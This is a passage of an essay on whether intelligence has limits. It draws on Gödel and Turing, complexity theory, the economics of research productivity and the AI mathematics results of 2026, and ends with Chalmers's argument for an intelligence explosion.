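A formal system consists of axioms and rules of proof that a machine could apply. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no such system can settle every question of arithmetic if it is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, and strong enough for some basic arithmetic. The core of the argument has four steps:

1. Number the statements and proofs of the system, so that claims about proofs become claims about numbers.
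2. Use the numbering to build a statement *G* that is true exactly when the system contains no proof of *G*.
3. If the system proved *G*, it could also confirm by calculation that this proof exists. It would then prove both *G* and its opposite, which a consistent system can't do.
4. So the system doesn't prove *G*, and *G* is therefore true.

J. B. Rosser later found a similar statement that a consistent system can neither prove nor disprove.

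Gödel also showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Anyone who trusts the system can add its consistency as a new axiom. The larger system proves *G*, but it has an undecided statement of its own. Turing's thesis, which distinguished ingenuity from intuition, examined what happens if one keeps adding the consistency of the latest system as an axiom. After infinitely many steps, one combines all the systems so far and carries on. The steps are numbered by the ordinals, as in Samuel Alexander's measure of intelligence.

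Feferman (1998) explains in *Ordinal logics* that Turing's sequence proves every true statement that all whole numbers have some property a calculation can check. "Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" has this form. For statements like this, at least, it seems that patience could again replace ingenuity.

The difficulty is that each ordinal has to be represented by a program, and different programs for the same ordinal generally lead to different theorems. For any true statement that every number passes a certain mechanical check, one can write a program that lists 0, 1, 2 and so on as long as each number passes, but that fails to represent an ordinal if any number does not. The sequence built on this program quickly proves the statement. But the program represents an ordinal only if the statement is true, so knowing that the program can be used is as hard as knowing whether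 the statement is true. Feferman concludes that without a clear reason for choosing one program over another, the sequence is problematic for its intended use.

Gödel's theorem guarantees undecided questions, but some of them take little ingenuity to settle. Someone who has added a consistency axiom a hundred times will find the next one routine. Another of Turing's theorems gives a better argument that new problems can't run out. In 1936 he proved that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a solver's ready methods amount to a program that answers some of these questions and is never wrong. It must leave infinitely many unanswered, because if it missed only finitely many, adding a list of the missing answers would give a program that answers every such question.

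So no machine can have a ready method for every problem, however much it learns. This doesn't guarantee a supply of problems worth solving, because nearly all the questions covered by Turing's theorem are about programs nobody would want to run, and many are probably too hard for any solver that will ever exist.

### Games with a best possible result

Some problems can be solved completely. In 2007, nearly two decades after the project began, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that checkers, which has about 5 × 10^20 positions, is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. No player, however intelligent, will beat a program that uses their results in a game that begins from the standard starting position.

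Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to follow every line of play to the end of the game. Hutter (2012) points out in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that nobody could do this in practice. He thinks the universe may contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player but probably not a perfect Go player, and that it is easy to invent a game that no possible computer could play perfectly. Chess skill therefore has an upper limit that players can approach but not reach in practice.

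A more recent limit applies to matrix multiplication, a basic operation on square tables of numbers. The school method takes about *n*³ steps for tables with *n* rows. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.81, and by August 2026 Google DeepMind had reduced it to 2.37117. Bill Gasarch reports in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October and proved in November that no arithmetic circuit, meaning a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications, can do better. Gasarch had wondered whether 2.25 might be the best possible exponent, but it had never occurred to him that anyone would prove it.

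For tables with 1,000 rows, *n*³ is a billion and *n*^2.25 is about 5.6 million. But methods with the same exponent can differ enormously in speed, and one with a low exponent may be too slow to be useful on tables of practical size. The proof rules out a lower exponent, but people can still find ingenious ways to make the calculation faster. It also doesn't limit anyone's ability to solve other problems.

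### Finding a solution and checking one

In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow uses the example of finding 300 members of a social network who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, because it contains only 44,850 pairs. But the number of possible groups of 300 in a network of three billion people has more than 2,200 digits, and nobody knows a method much faster than trying them all.

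A problem belongs to the class P if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*². It belongs to NP if a machine can check a proposed solution that quickly. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem in NP is also in P. The search for groups of friends is one of tens of thousands of NP-complete problems. A fast method for any of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

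Whether P equals NP bears on ingenuity as Turing described it. A machine can check a formal proof quickly. If P equals NP, it can also find a proof quickly, as long as a reasonably short one exists, and the patient search that replaces ingenuity would no longer take thousands of years. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow recalls the joke that a proof of P = NP would win all seven million-dollar prizes the Clay Mathematics Institute announced in 2000, because its discoverer could use it to solve the other six problems.

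Whether P equals NP may not matter much in practice. If it does, the fast method could still take *n*^100 steps, which counts as fast under the definition but means 10^100 steps for a problem of size 10. If it doesn't, every fast method fails on some cases of an NP-complete problem, but those may not be cases anyone cares about. Fortnow expected in 2022 that AI would bring most of the benefits of P = NP without breaking the codes that protect private data. He now thinks that, apart from codebreaking, we are running out of real-world problems that we would still need P = NP to solve.

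P = NP would also help little with problems whose solutions cannot be checked quickly. For example, a machine could prove any theorem we gave it and still be poor at deciding which theorems deserve attention.

### The hypothesis that fell in 2026

Even if P and NP differ, the hard problems in NP might take only slightly longer to solve than P allows. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed a stronger claim, the exponential time hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, which can be pictured as a puzzle with *n* switches. Each condition specifies positions for three switches and requires at least one of the three to be in its specified position. The solver has to work out whether some setting of the switches meets every condition.

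Trying every setting takes up to 2^*n* attempts. According to the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed number *c* above zero, so a cleverer method might lower the exponent, but not below *cn*.

OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with an AI-generated proof, which Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the core of a second refutation on 16 October with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). In OpenAI's method, the exponent is at most a constant times *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*), apart from a factor that grows much more slowly. The fraction of *n* shrinks towards zero, so no fixed *c* can be right. With logarithms to base 2, and leaving out the constant, it shrinks like this:

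| Number of switches | log log *n* / √(log *n*) |
|---|---|
| 2^20 (about a million) | 0.97 |
| 2^100 | 0.66 |
| 2^10,000 | 0.13 |
| 2^1,000,000 | 0.02 |

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the details of the new method that it tries every setting on any puzzle with fewer than 2^131,071 switches and conditions. The observable universe contains fewer than 2^300 atoms, so no computer could store a puzzle large enough to benefit from the method. Fortnow is confident that it will never beat the programs people already use for these puzzles.

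It doesn't speed up every other problem in NP either. One example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour of a list of cities. Turning the problem for 100 cities into a switch puzzle can take one switch for each pairing of a city with a place in the tour, which is 10,000 switches before adding any for the distances. Even a method that took only 2^(0.02*n*) steps for *n* switches would then need 2^200 steps, whereas the best existing method for the original problem takes roughly 2^100. Researchers would need a much faster method for 3-SAT than either company found to get comparable speed-ups throughout NP.

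The refutation matters more for what people can claim to know about limits. Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many existing methods, including trying every group of friends, were close to the best possible. Those arguments have lost their support, although, as Computational Complexity points out, their conclusions may still be true. Any claimed limit on intelligence that rests on an unproved conjecture about computation could lose its support in the same way.

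P versus NP remains open. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) lowered his confidence that P differs from NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation. He raised it to 96% in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic counterpart of that conjecture, about how many additions and multiplications certain formulas need. These small changes seem right, since the new method for 3-SAT is still far slower than any that would put the problem in P.

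### McDermott's complexity argument

In 2012, the AI researcher Drew McDermott used the conjecture that P ≠ NP to argue against Chalmers's case for an intelligence explosion. Chalmers had suggested that people might build AI by an extendible method, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. In McDermott's precise version of this idea, each improvement must yield a program that solves, in polynomial time, every case of an NP-complete problem up to a certain size, and that size must grow with each step. He argued that no method can do this if P ≠ NP.

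Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon replied in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) that an intelligence explosion only requires a program to keep improving itself until it vastly outperforms people. They agreed that P probably doesn't equal NP but denied that this makes an explosion less plausible. According to Muehlhauser, McDermott accepted the reply.

He was right to accept it. People can't solve every case of an NP-complete problem quickly either, so the limit doesn't distinguish us from better minds. A delivery company can do very well with routes that are 1% longer than the shortest ones, and a machine could design excellent computer chips without proving that a design is the best possible.

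The obstacle in McDermott's argument is still real, because a large gain in speed can bring only a small gain in what a machine can do. If each extra switch doubles the work, a machine a thousand times as fast can handle only ten more switches in the same time. A better method can help much more. If a machine has time for 50 switches when each one doubles the work, a new method that multiplies the work by only 1.3 per switch lets it handle 132. Making the machine a thousand times as fast would then add another 26.

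McDermott also objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers answers that his argument uses an extendible method only to get from human-level AI to something more intelligent, which takes a small extension. He expects more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods after that. Complexity theory doesn't establish whether they would find them fast enough.

### Classes of computation

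Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher who works on logic and AI, argued for a more basic limit. As Chalmers summarises the argument, an ordinary computer can never create a system that computes things no ordinary computer can, such as the answer to Turing's question of whether any given program will stop. Bringsjord concludes that a series of systems that starts with ordinary AI can never reach superintelligence. He also argues that people already have this greater computing power, so AI can't even reach the human level.

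Chalmers replies that a mind's intelligence doesn't depend only on its class of computation. If people belong to the same class as ordinary computers, that class includes mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein. Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any person is near the top of that class, so ordinary machines could be much more intelligent than we are.

The classes ignore time, so this answer is less decisive than it seems. A programmable pocket calculator with unlimited memory would belong to the same class as the largest data centre, although it might take a million years to do a minute of the data centre's work.

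Chalmers also suspects that machines could cross the boundary. If nature contains processes that no computer can imitate, an ordinary machine might observe and manipulate them, and so build a device that uses them. If human brains rely on such processes, engineers could presumably build artificial systems that do too.

The claim that people belong to the higher class often rests on Gödel's theorem. Proponents argue that a person can see that *G* is true although the system can't prove it. But a person can conclude that *G* is true only if they know that the system is consistent, and people have no infallible way of knowing that about a complicated system. Chalmers rejects these arguments as well.

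### Speed, resources and physical limits

Marcus Hutter, who devised the theory of universal intelligence with Shane Legg, says it suggests an upper bound on intelligence. Machines could come closer and closer to the score of the ideal agent AIXI but never reach it. He writes that, at face value, this would make an intelligence explosion impossible.

The bound exists partly because Legg and Hutter capped the reward in each environment. An exam marked out of 100 also has a highest mark, even if one person with full marks knows far more than another. Hutter suggests that a tiny lead near the top of the scale could decide which agent survives. He doubts that people are already close to the top but says he can't rule it out.

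Hutter also distinguishes a rise in speed from a rise in intelligence. If an agent and its surroundings both run twice as fast, the agent won't notice any difference. If only the agent speeds up, it has longer to think about each observation but gets less new information for each hour of its own thinking. If only the surroundings speed up, it has more information for each decision but less time to consider it. He suspects there is a limit to how much either change can help.

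The effect of extra computing power on intelligence depends on how it is used. In a simulated society, using it to run more individuals would leave each one with the same resources, though a larger society might invent things faster. Hutter considers an intelligence explosion implausible if computing power stays fixed, even if algorithms improve. This may be too pessimistic, because a better algorithm can let the same machine do much more. But the result on matrix multiplication shows that such gains must end for some problems.

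The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that physics limits a kilogram of matter to about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. Hutter gives the usual estimates for a human brain as 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second. A one-kilogram computer running at that limit would therefore be at least 10^34 times as fast as a brain, so physics gives no reason to expect progress to stop near the human level.

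A machine 5 × 10^34 times as fast could handle only about 115 more switches on a problem where each extra switch doubles the work. Lloyd also estimated in 2002 that the observable universe can have performed no more than about 10^120 operations in its history, too few to try every setting of 400 switches. Some problems of modest size are therefore out of reach of any physical machine that has no better method than exhaustive search.

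The speed of light limits how quickly a civilisation can gather more resources. After *t* years it can have used only matter within *t* light years of its starting point, a region whose volume grows as the cube of time. Exponential growth eventually overtakes cubic growth, so a civilisation can't keep doubling its computing power at regular intervals forever by spreading outwards. Hutter notes that improving the computers doesn't avoid the limit, because progress stops once they are as efficient as physics allows. If only a finite amount of matter and energy is ever within reach, any mind that needs them to think can solve only finitely many of the infinitely many problems in mathematics.

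### Endless problems and an optimum

The physicist David Deutsch is more optimistic. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that problems are inevitable, because each solution raises new ones, but that they are soluble. He calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can in principle understand any explanation that any mind could, much as a universal computer can run any program given enough time and memory. On this view, a machine could think faster than people and hold more in memory, but people could in principle understand any explanation it produced.

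Deutsch's claim that problems never end is a plausible generalisation from the history of science. Turing's theorem supports it only for mathematics, and doesn't show that the problems will stay interesting. The claim about understanding depends heavily on the qualifier "in principle". A person who checked one step of a proof every second, nonstop, would need almost 32 years to check a proof with a billion steps. A mind that could check the same proof in a minute would far outperform people in practice, even if both were universal.

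François Chollet has recently proposed a different limit, on how efficiently a system can learn. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a post in which he calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", which is similar to his 2019 definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning. He compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, because once the ball is nearly a sphere, further work makes little difference. In Towell's account, Chollet thinks people are already close to the optimum and can get most of a machine's advantages in speed and memory by using tools.

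Towell accepts that there is an optimum but argues, citing the no-free-lunch theorem, that it depends on the kind of problem. Human minds may be close to the best possible at the problems our ancestors faced and far from it at others. He also doubts that tools remove the difference in memory. Someone can write 500 variables in a notebook but can think about only a few at once, and may miss a pattern that involves them all. This is also a difficulty for Deutsch, although people can sometimes deal with such patterns by inventing a concept that summarises many variables.

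Towell's main example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It solved a problem that people had failed to solve for decades, but it learned from more than 100,000 known protein structures. This suggests that a system doesn't have to learn especially efficiently to achieve what people couldn't. AlphaFold isn't evidence that a machine can learn more efficiently than people.

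In statistics, there is a known limit to how efficiently a method can use data, but accuracy can keep improving as more data is collected. Estimating how often a coin lands heads is a simple example. For a roughly fair coin, the best ordinary estimate from 100 tosses is typically off by about five percentage points, and no method can do much better with the same tosses. With 10,000 tosses, the typical error falls to half a point. A method that wastes half its data can reach the same accuracy with 20,000 tosses.

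So a limit on efficiency restricts how much one can gain by redesigning the learner, but it doesn't by itself limit what a system can achieve. If a learner needs 25% more data than the best possible one, a perfect design would reduce the data it needs by only a fifth. Further progress would have to come from more data, computing or time. In medicine, for example, a perfect learner might need fewer patients for a drug trial, or find an early sign of the result in their blood, but it would still have to wait ten years to observe their health at ten years directly.

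## What the record of discovery shows

For most of history, the only way to get more discoveries was to have more people work on them. Economists have measured how much the extra researchers contributed, and in 2026 the first large record of discoveries by machines came from mathematics.

### Output per researcher

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the product of two factors:

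growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If the number of researchers rises while growth stays level, research productivity must have fallen. Bloom and colleagues' main example is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971. To estimate the number of researchers behind this growth, they added up the research spending of about 40 companies and divided it by the pay of highly educated workers. By 2014 that number had risen 18-fold, so each researcher was producing an eighteenth as much growth. In the 2017 version of their study, they did similar calculations for crops and for the whole American economy.

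| | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn, research on seeds only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Corn, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | 12-fold |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

For corn, productivity fell by more than effort rose because yields also grew more slowly. The size of these falls depends on which research is counted, as the two rows for corn show. For cotton, productivity rose when research on pests and weeds was included.

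The results also depend on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues define one as a fixed percentage improvement, and they admit that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that a fixed percentage is an odd baseline. After the number of transistors has doubled 25 times, the next doubling adds about 33 million times as many as the first did. Output per researcher has risen more than a millionfold if it is counted in transistors instead of percentages.

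The choice of unit can't explain every case. For new drugs, Bloom and colleagues counted how many the American regulator approved each year, and approvals per unit of research still fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, before partly recovering. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) uses declines like these as a reason to doubt that machine intelligence will keep accelerating.

None of these series measures anyone's ingenuity. Chip designers in 2014 may have been more ingenious than those of 1971 and still each have contributed a smaller percentage improvement, if the remaining problems had become harder. Comparing the two generations would require giving them the same new problems, and the problems of 1971 are no longer new to anyone trained in the field. Bloom and colleagues do allow for one change in the researchers themselves, giving less weight to newcomers if companies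 run out of talented people and hire less able ones at lower pay.

### The burden of knowledge

Some of the decline may come from how much a researcher now has to learn before discovering anything new. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the “Death of the Renaissance Man”* (2008), the economist Benjamin Jones argues that this learning takes longer as knowledge accumulates.

Jones used records of 2.1 million American patents granted between 1975 and 1999 and found the ages of about 55,000 inventors. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. The age at which people made their first invention rose by about 0.66 years per decade, and inventors who worked alone became less likely to change fields. The microprocessor is one of Jones's examples of divided knowledge. Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor worked out its general design but didn't know how to turn it into a working chip, so they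 had to rely on Federico Faggin, who did.

Inventors in fields with more to learn were no older when they made their first invention, but they were more specialised and worked in larger teams. Jones argues that people won't train longer in one field if another offers the same income for less study, so fields with more to learn have to divide their knowledge among more people.

The measured changes are too small to explain much of the decline by themselves. If 2.33 inventors now produce what 1.73 used to, output per inventor has fallen by about a quarter. Starting 0.66 years later each decade shortens a 35-year career by only about 2% per decade. Over the same 24 years, research productivity in chips fell about fivefold, assuming its average rate of decline. Narrow expertise may also hold back research in ways these figures don't measure, such as when nobody has an idea because it requires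 knowledge from two fields.

The burden also arises because each person has to learn everything from the beginning. A new copy of an AI model already has whatever the original learned, so machines would avoid much of this burden. They would still face a shortage of easy problems.

### Combining old ideas

More knowledge also means more material to build with. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, models new ideas as combinations of old ones. Each success becomes an ingredient for further combinations, as the light bulb did for the headlight. An example in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an article on the economics of innovation, shows how quickly the combinations multiply. Suppose there are 100 ideas to start with, and 1% of all pairs of ideas turn out to be useful. Rounding down each time gives:

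| Round | Ideas at the start | New pairs to test | Useful new ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 |
| 7 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | 1,529,634 |

Growth is slow at first and then explosive. But if each test costs $1 million, the output of the American economy in 2020, about $21 trillion, would pay for 21 million tests a year. That covers every pair in round six but only about a seventh of those in round seven. From then on, progress depends on how many tests people can afford. Weitzman concludes that growth is ultimately limited more by our ability to process new ideas into usable form than by our ability to generate them.

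Growth after that depends on how the share of useful combinations changes. If the share stays the same, growth can continue at a steady percentage. If combining ideas gets steadily harder, growth can stop, and if it gets easier, growth can become explosive again. Nobody knows which of these assumptions holds over the long run.

Useful ideas also vary in quality. Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, later treated the quality of each combination as a random draw from a distribution in which excellent ideas are very rare. On a bell curve, someone whose best idea is five standard deviations above the average needs about 3.5 million more draws to beat it, and at six standard deviations, about a billion. Jones shows that the number of combinations can grow fast enough to offset this increasing difficulty, leaving steady exponential growth. According to the article on innovation, this works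 only if researchers can pick out the promising combinations without testing each one.

Picking out promising combinations is close to what Turing meant by ingenuity. The mathematician Henri Poincaré viewed invention similarly, writing that useless combinations hardly ever occur to the inventor. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018), whose model the article also describes, doubt that AI could search the possibilities forever. With 266 ideas, there are about as many combinations of all sizes as there are atoms in the observable universe. That rules out examining every combination, but it doesn't show how well a machine could choose among them. The vast number of domino arrangements, for example, doesn't prevent anyone from noticing the colours of the squares.

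### Culture and the gap between people and chimpanzees

Each generation inherits combinations that earlier ones have already tested. The philosopher Neil Levy (2016), in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, argues that this inheritance explains human success better than individual intellect. In 1846 two British ships under Sir John Franklin became stuck in the ice at King William Island in the Arctic. The crews were well equipped and Franklin was on his fourth Arctic voyage, but everyone died. The Netsilik Inuit regarded the same island as rich in resources. About half a century later Roald Amundsen survived two winters there, using skills the Inuit taught him.

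Those skills included making layered boots and parkas from caribou skin and building snow houses that stayed above 10 °C inside when it was below −25 °C outside. Levy thinks no one could invent all of this alone. Even copying can fail if someone leaves out a step. Members of the Burke and Wills expedition across Australia in 1861 ground the seeds of the nardoo plant, as they had seen Aboriginal people do, but didn't roast them first. The food filled them up while depriving them of vitamin B, which probably hastened their deaths.

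The Arctic comparison isn't a clean experiment. Franklin had more than a hundred men to feed and Amundsen's party numbered seven, which would have mattered even if both groups had known the same things. But Levy's general point is hard to dispute, because few people anywhere could make their own clothes, tools and medicines without learning from others.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the gap between people and chimpanzees as a sign of what greater intelligence could achieve. Levy, however, thinks that culture accounts for most of the difference in achievement, and that the problem-solving power people have just from their brains is "not very much more impressive" than that of gorillas or baboons. This fits fairly well with Herrmann and colleagues' finding that young children beat chimpanzees at learning from others but not at physical problems.

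Levy also cites an experiment in which adults used a rake the wrong way round to pull in sweets, so many slipped between the tines. Chimpanzees turned the rake over and got more sweets, while children tended to copy the adults. Copying was the less intelligent response to this problem, but a child who copies can learn a technique that nobody alive could have invented or can fully explain.

Culture can't be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees raised in human homes have not learned engineering. Human minds must differ in some way that allows knowledge to accumulate, though the difference may be modest. Suppose each generation invents ten techniques and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. If it passes on 50%, the stock of techniques levels off at 20. At 90% it levels off at 100, and at 99% at 1,000. Going from 90% to 99% makes copying only 10% more complete, but it multiplies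 the stock by ten.

The huge gap in achievement between people and chimpanzees is therefore a poor measure of the difference in their intelligence. Machines slightly better than people could still end up with much greater powers if they were better at building on one another's work, because a small advantage could grow large over time.

Levy accepts that AI systems could have a culture of their own, and that enough intelligence might make one unnecessary. Drawing on Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, who study how cultures evolve, he also says that copying works best when surroundings change at a moderate pace. If they change very quickly, old solutions stop working, and inventing new ones becomes more valuable than copying. AI models already learn much of our culture from text, so their achievements, like ours, reflect both what they inherited and what they can work out.

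### The AI mathematics of 2026

Problems that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades are a good test of machine ingenuity, because a model can't have memorised the answers. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called this the first historically significant proof by an AI model. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics and was trying it on a collection of Erdős's problems.

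The model used known mathematical tools where nobody seems to have used them before, which makes the result a good example of Weitzman's recombination. The mathematician Sébastien Bubeck, who leads this work at OpenAI, said that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Its work still counts as ingenuity, since it had no ready method for the problem. Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

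In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggests that people had made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. Quanta Magazine reports that AI also found a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had said could not exist. The experts' beliefs may have kept them from seeing the solution, as happened to the people who saw Duncker's boxes full of tacks. Part of AI's advantage in such cases could come from searching where people have given up.

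Reports of successes are hard to interpret without the number of failures. In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which gives solutions to ten long-open problems, and said the computing needed to find them would cost roughly $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had tried without success.

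A much larger release on 6 October gave a better idea of how often the model failed. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. The results were varied. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, includes a faster way to multiply whole numbers and a proof that five colours are not enough to colour a plane so that points one unit apart always have different colours.

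OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error and repaired 14 others, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). About 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer could check, as the Xena Project reported in November.

One of the computer-checked results is the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns puzzles in which each condition links two unknowns, and the value of one determines the value of the other. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which nearly all the conditions can hold at once from those in which hardly any can. This implies that, for many practical problems, finding even slightly better approximate answers than the standard methods give is also NP-hard.

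Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof invents a completely new construction. If so, it goes beyond applying known tools in a new place. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) also quotes Moshkovitz's first impression of the text: "It feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics." Nobody had yet understood the proof when Moshkovitz made these comments. The computer check established that the proof was correct, but only people who have studied it can judge how new its ideas are.

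People had also been getting close to the result. After seven years of work on related problems, Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students had proved a weaker statement and were still writing it up when they heard rumours of OpenAI's proof. They posted a 95-page draft three days later. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes their rush to publish before OpenAI did.

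### Ingenuity, search and who chose the problems

To get these results, the model must have been very good at narrowing the options, which is ingenuity in Turing's sense. Blind search can't have produced the results, because it could take thousands of years to find even a 20-step proof, and research proofs are far longer.

OpenAI's model also tried 4,000 problems. A mathematician who seriously attempted 50 open problems in a career, with the same 9% success rate, would succeed on four or five. The model's total of 372 would be about 80 times higher only because it tried 80 times as many problems. Its success rate is therefore better evidence of ingenuity than its total, and 9% is remarkable for problems that experts had left unsolved. But the rate depends on how people chose the problems, since a list with more easy or neglected ones would have produced more successes.

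People posed the problems behind all these results and decided which ones mattered. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) describes learning that the August batch had settled a question Yuen had spent a couple of years on as a graduate student, and writes of these problems, "I feel their importance in my bones". The model didn't have to judge which problems were important, because people had already done so. Epoch AI's staff found that models given open-ended research tended to reuse existing ideas, so success on well-posed problems may not carry over to choosing good ones.

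The model seems to have chosen most of the methods in the October release itself, since a single prompt leaves little room for human guidance. People dispute where the method for another result came from. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the million-dollar Clay prize problems. Its computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, or about a century of continuous work in total.

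The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says the prompts Buckmaster typed into its coding tool during the previous two months couldn't have influenced its model. Live Science described the dispute in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026).

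The agents carried out a difficult plan, which came from other people if Buckmaster is right but which the agents may have found themselves if OpenAI is right. We can't tell from the published proof, because researchers often arrive at the same method independently. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that infinite speeds can occur without any outside force, which Terence Tao described in a post that month. They also relied heavily on AI, so credit for that proof is hard to divide between people and machines too.

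### What the record can establish about limits

Falling research productivity is compatible with endless growth, though it can look like the approach of a limit. Suppose that each doubling of chip density makes the next one harder by the same proportion, at the rate implied by the data from 1971 to 2014. If the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, each doubling would have taken about 14% longer than the one before. The first would have taken two years and the eleventh nearly eight. By 2014 chips would have become roughly a thousand times as dense, instead of about three million times. The doublings would have continued to slow, but they would not have stopped until chips reached physical limits.

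Successes are better evidence about limits than failures are. A correct solution to an old problem proves that the problem was within reach, and in 2026 such solutions disproved several confident claims about what AI could not do. A failure could mean that the problem is beyond the solver, that the solver needed more time, or that no proof exists. Failures are more informative when someone already knows a solution. In February 2026, for example, leading mathematicians set a challenge called First Proof, made up of ten research problems that they had already solved. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes the company's attempts at all ten.

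A run of successes can't show that there is no limit, either. People had accumulated unsolved problems for decades before the machines arrived. Suppose that 400 of the 4,000 were within the model's reach, and that people pose another 20 of that kind each year. The model could solve nearly 400 in its first year but only about 20 in each later year, even though its ability hadn't changed. To keep up the first year's pace, it would have to get better at solving problems or find good new ones itself.

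OpenAI could learn something about this by running the same model again on the roughly 3,600 problems for which it reported no progress. If the model solved many of them, more search would have been enough. If it solved hardly any, further progress would probably need a better model.

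## What follows for the argument that intelligence will rise step by step

If models could design better models, people would no longer have to supply each improvement. David Chalmers set out the conditions under which this process would make machines far more intelligent than people. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to explain which condition fails.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is his name for a machine as far beyond the most intelligent people as they are beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

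1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build them. The term doesn't cover everything that could prevent an intelligence explosion, because that would make the conclusion trivial.

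In 2010 Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. The first premise is less controversial now. Mollick thinks a current model almost matches most experts at most intellectual work done on a computer. The second premise relies on extendible methods, meaning methods that produce greater intelligence when they are improved. Having children isn't one, because having better sex doesn't produce more intelligent children. Machine learning probably is, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

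The third premise contains the explosion. Call the first machine that is more intelligent than its creator AI₁, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between the two. Each later machine in the series is the work of the one before it and exceeds it by at least δ. The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁, by definition.
2. Absent defeaters, each machine in the series will create the next.
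3. A series that never ends will eventually reach AI++.

This is an argument by mathematical induction. AI₁ leads to AI₂, AI₂ leads to AI₃, and so on through every whole number. Because each step adds at least δ, the series cannot converge to a limit. If people scored 100 and δ were 10, the machines would reach 10,000 within 990 steps.

Step 2 depends on the proportionality thesis, the claim that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. People can build AI₁, which is δ more intelligent than they are. If the thesis is true, the best machine AI₁ can build is at least δ better than the best that people can build. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one type of system, not for all possible minds, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence, perhaps a hundred.

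### Steady gains and shrinking gains

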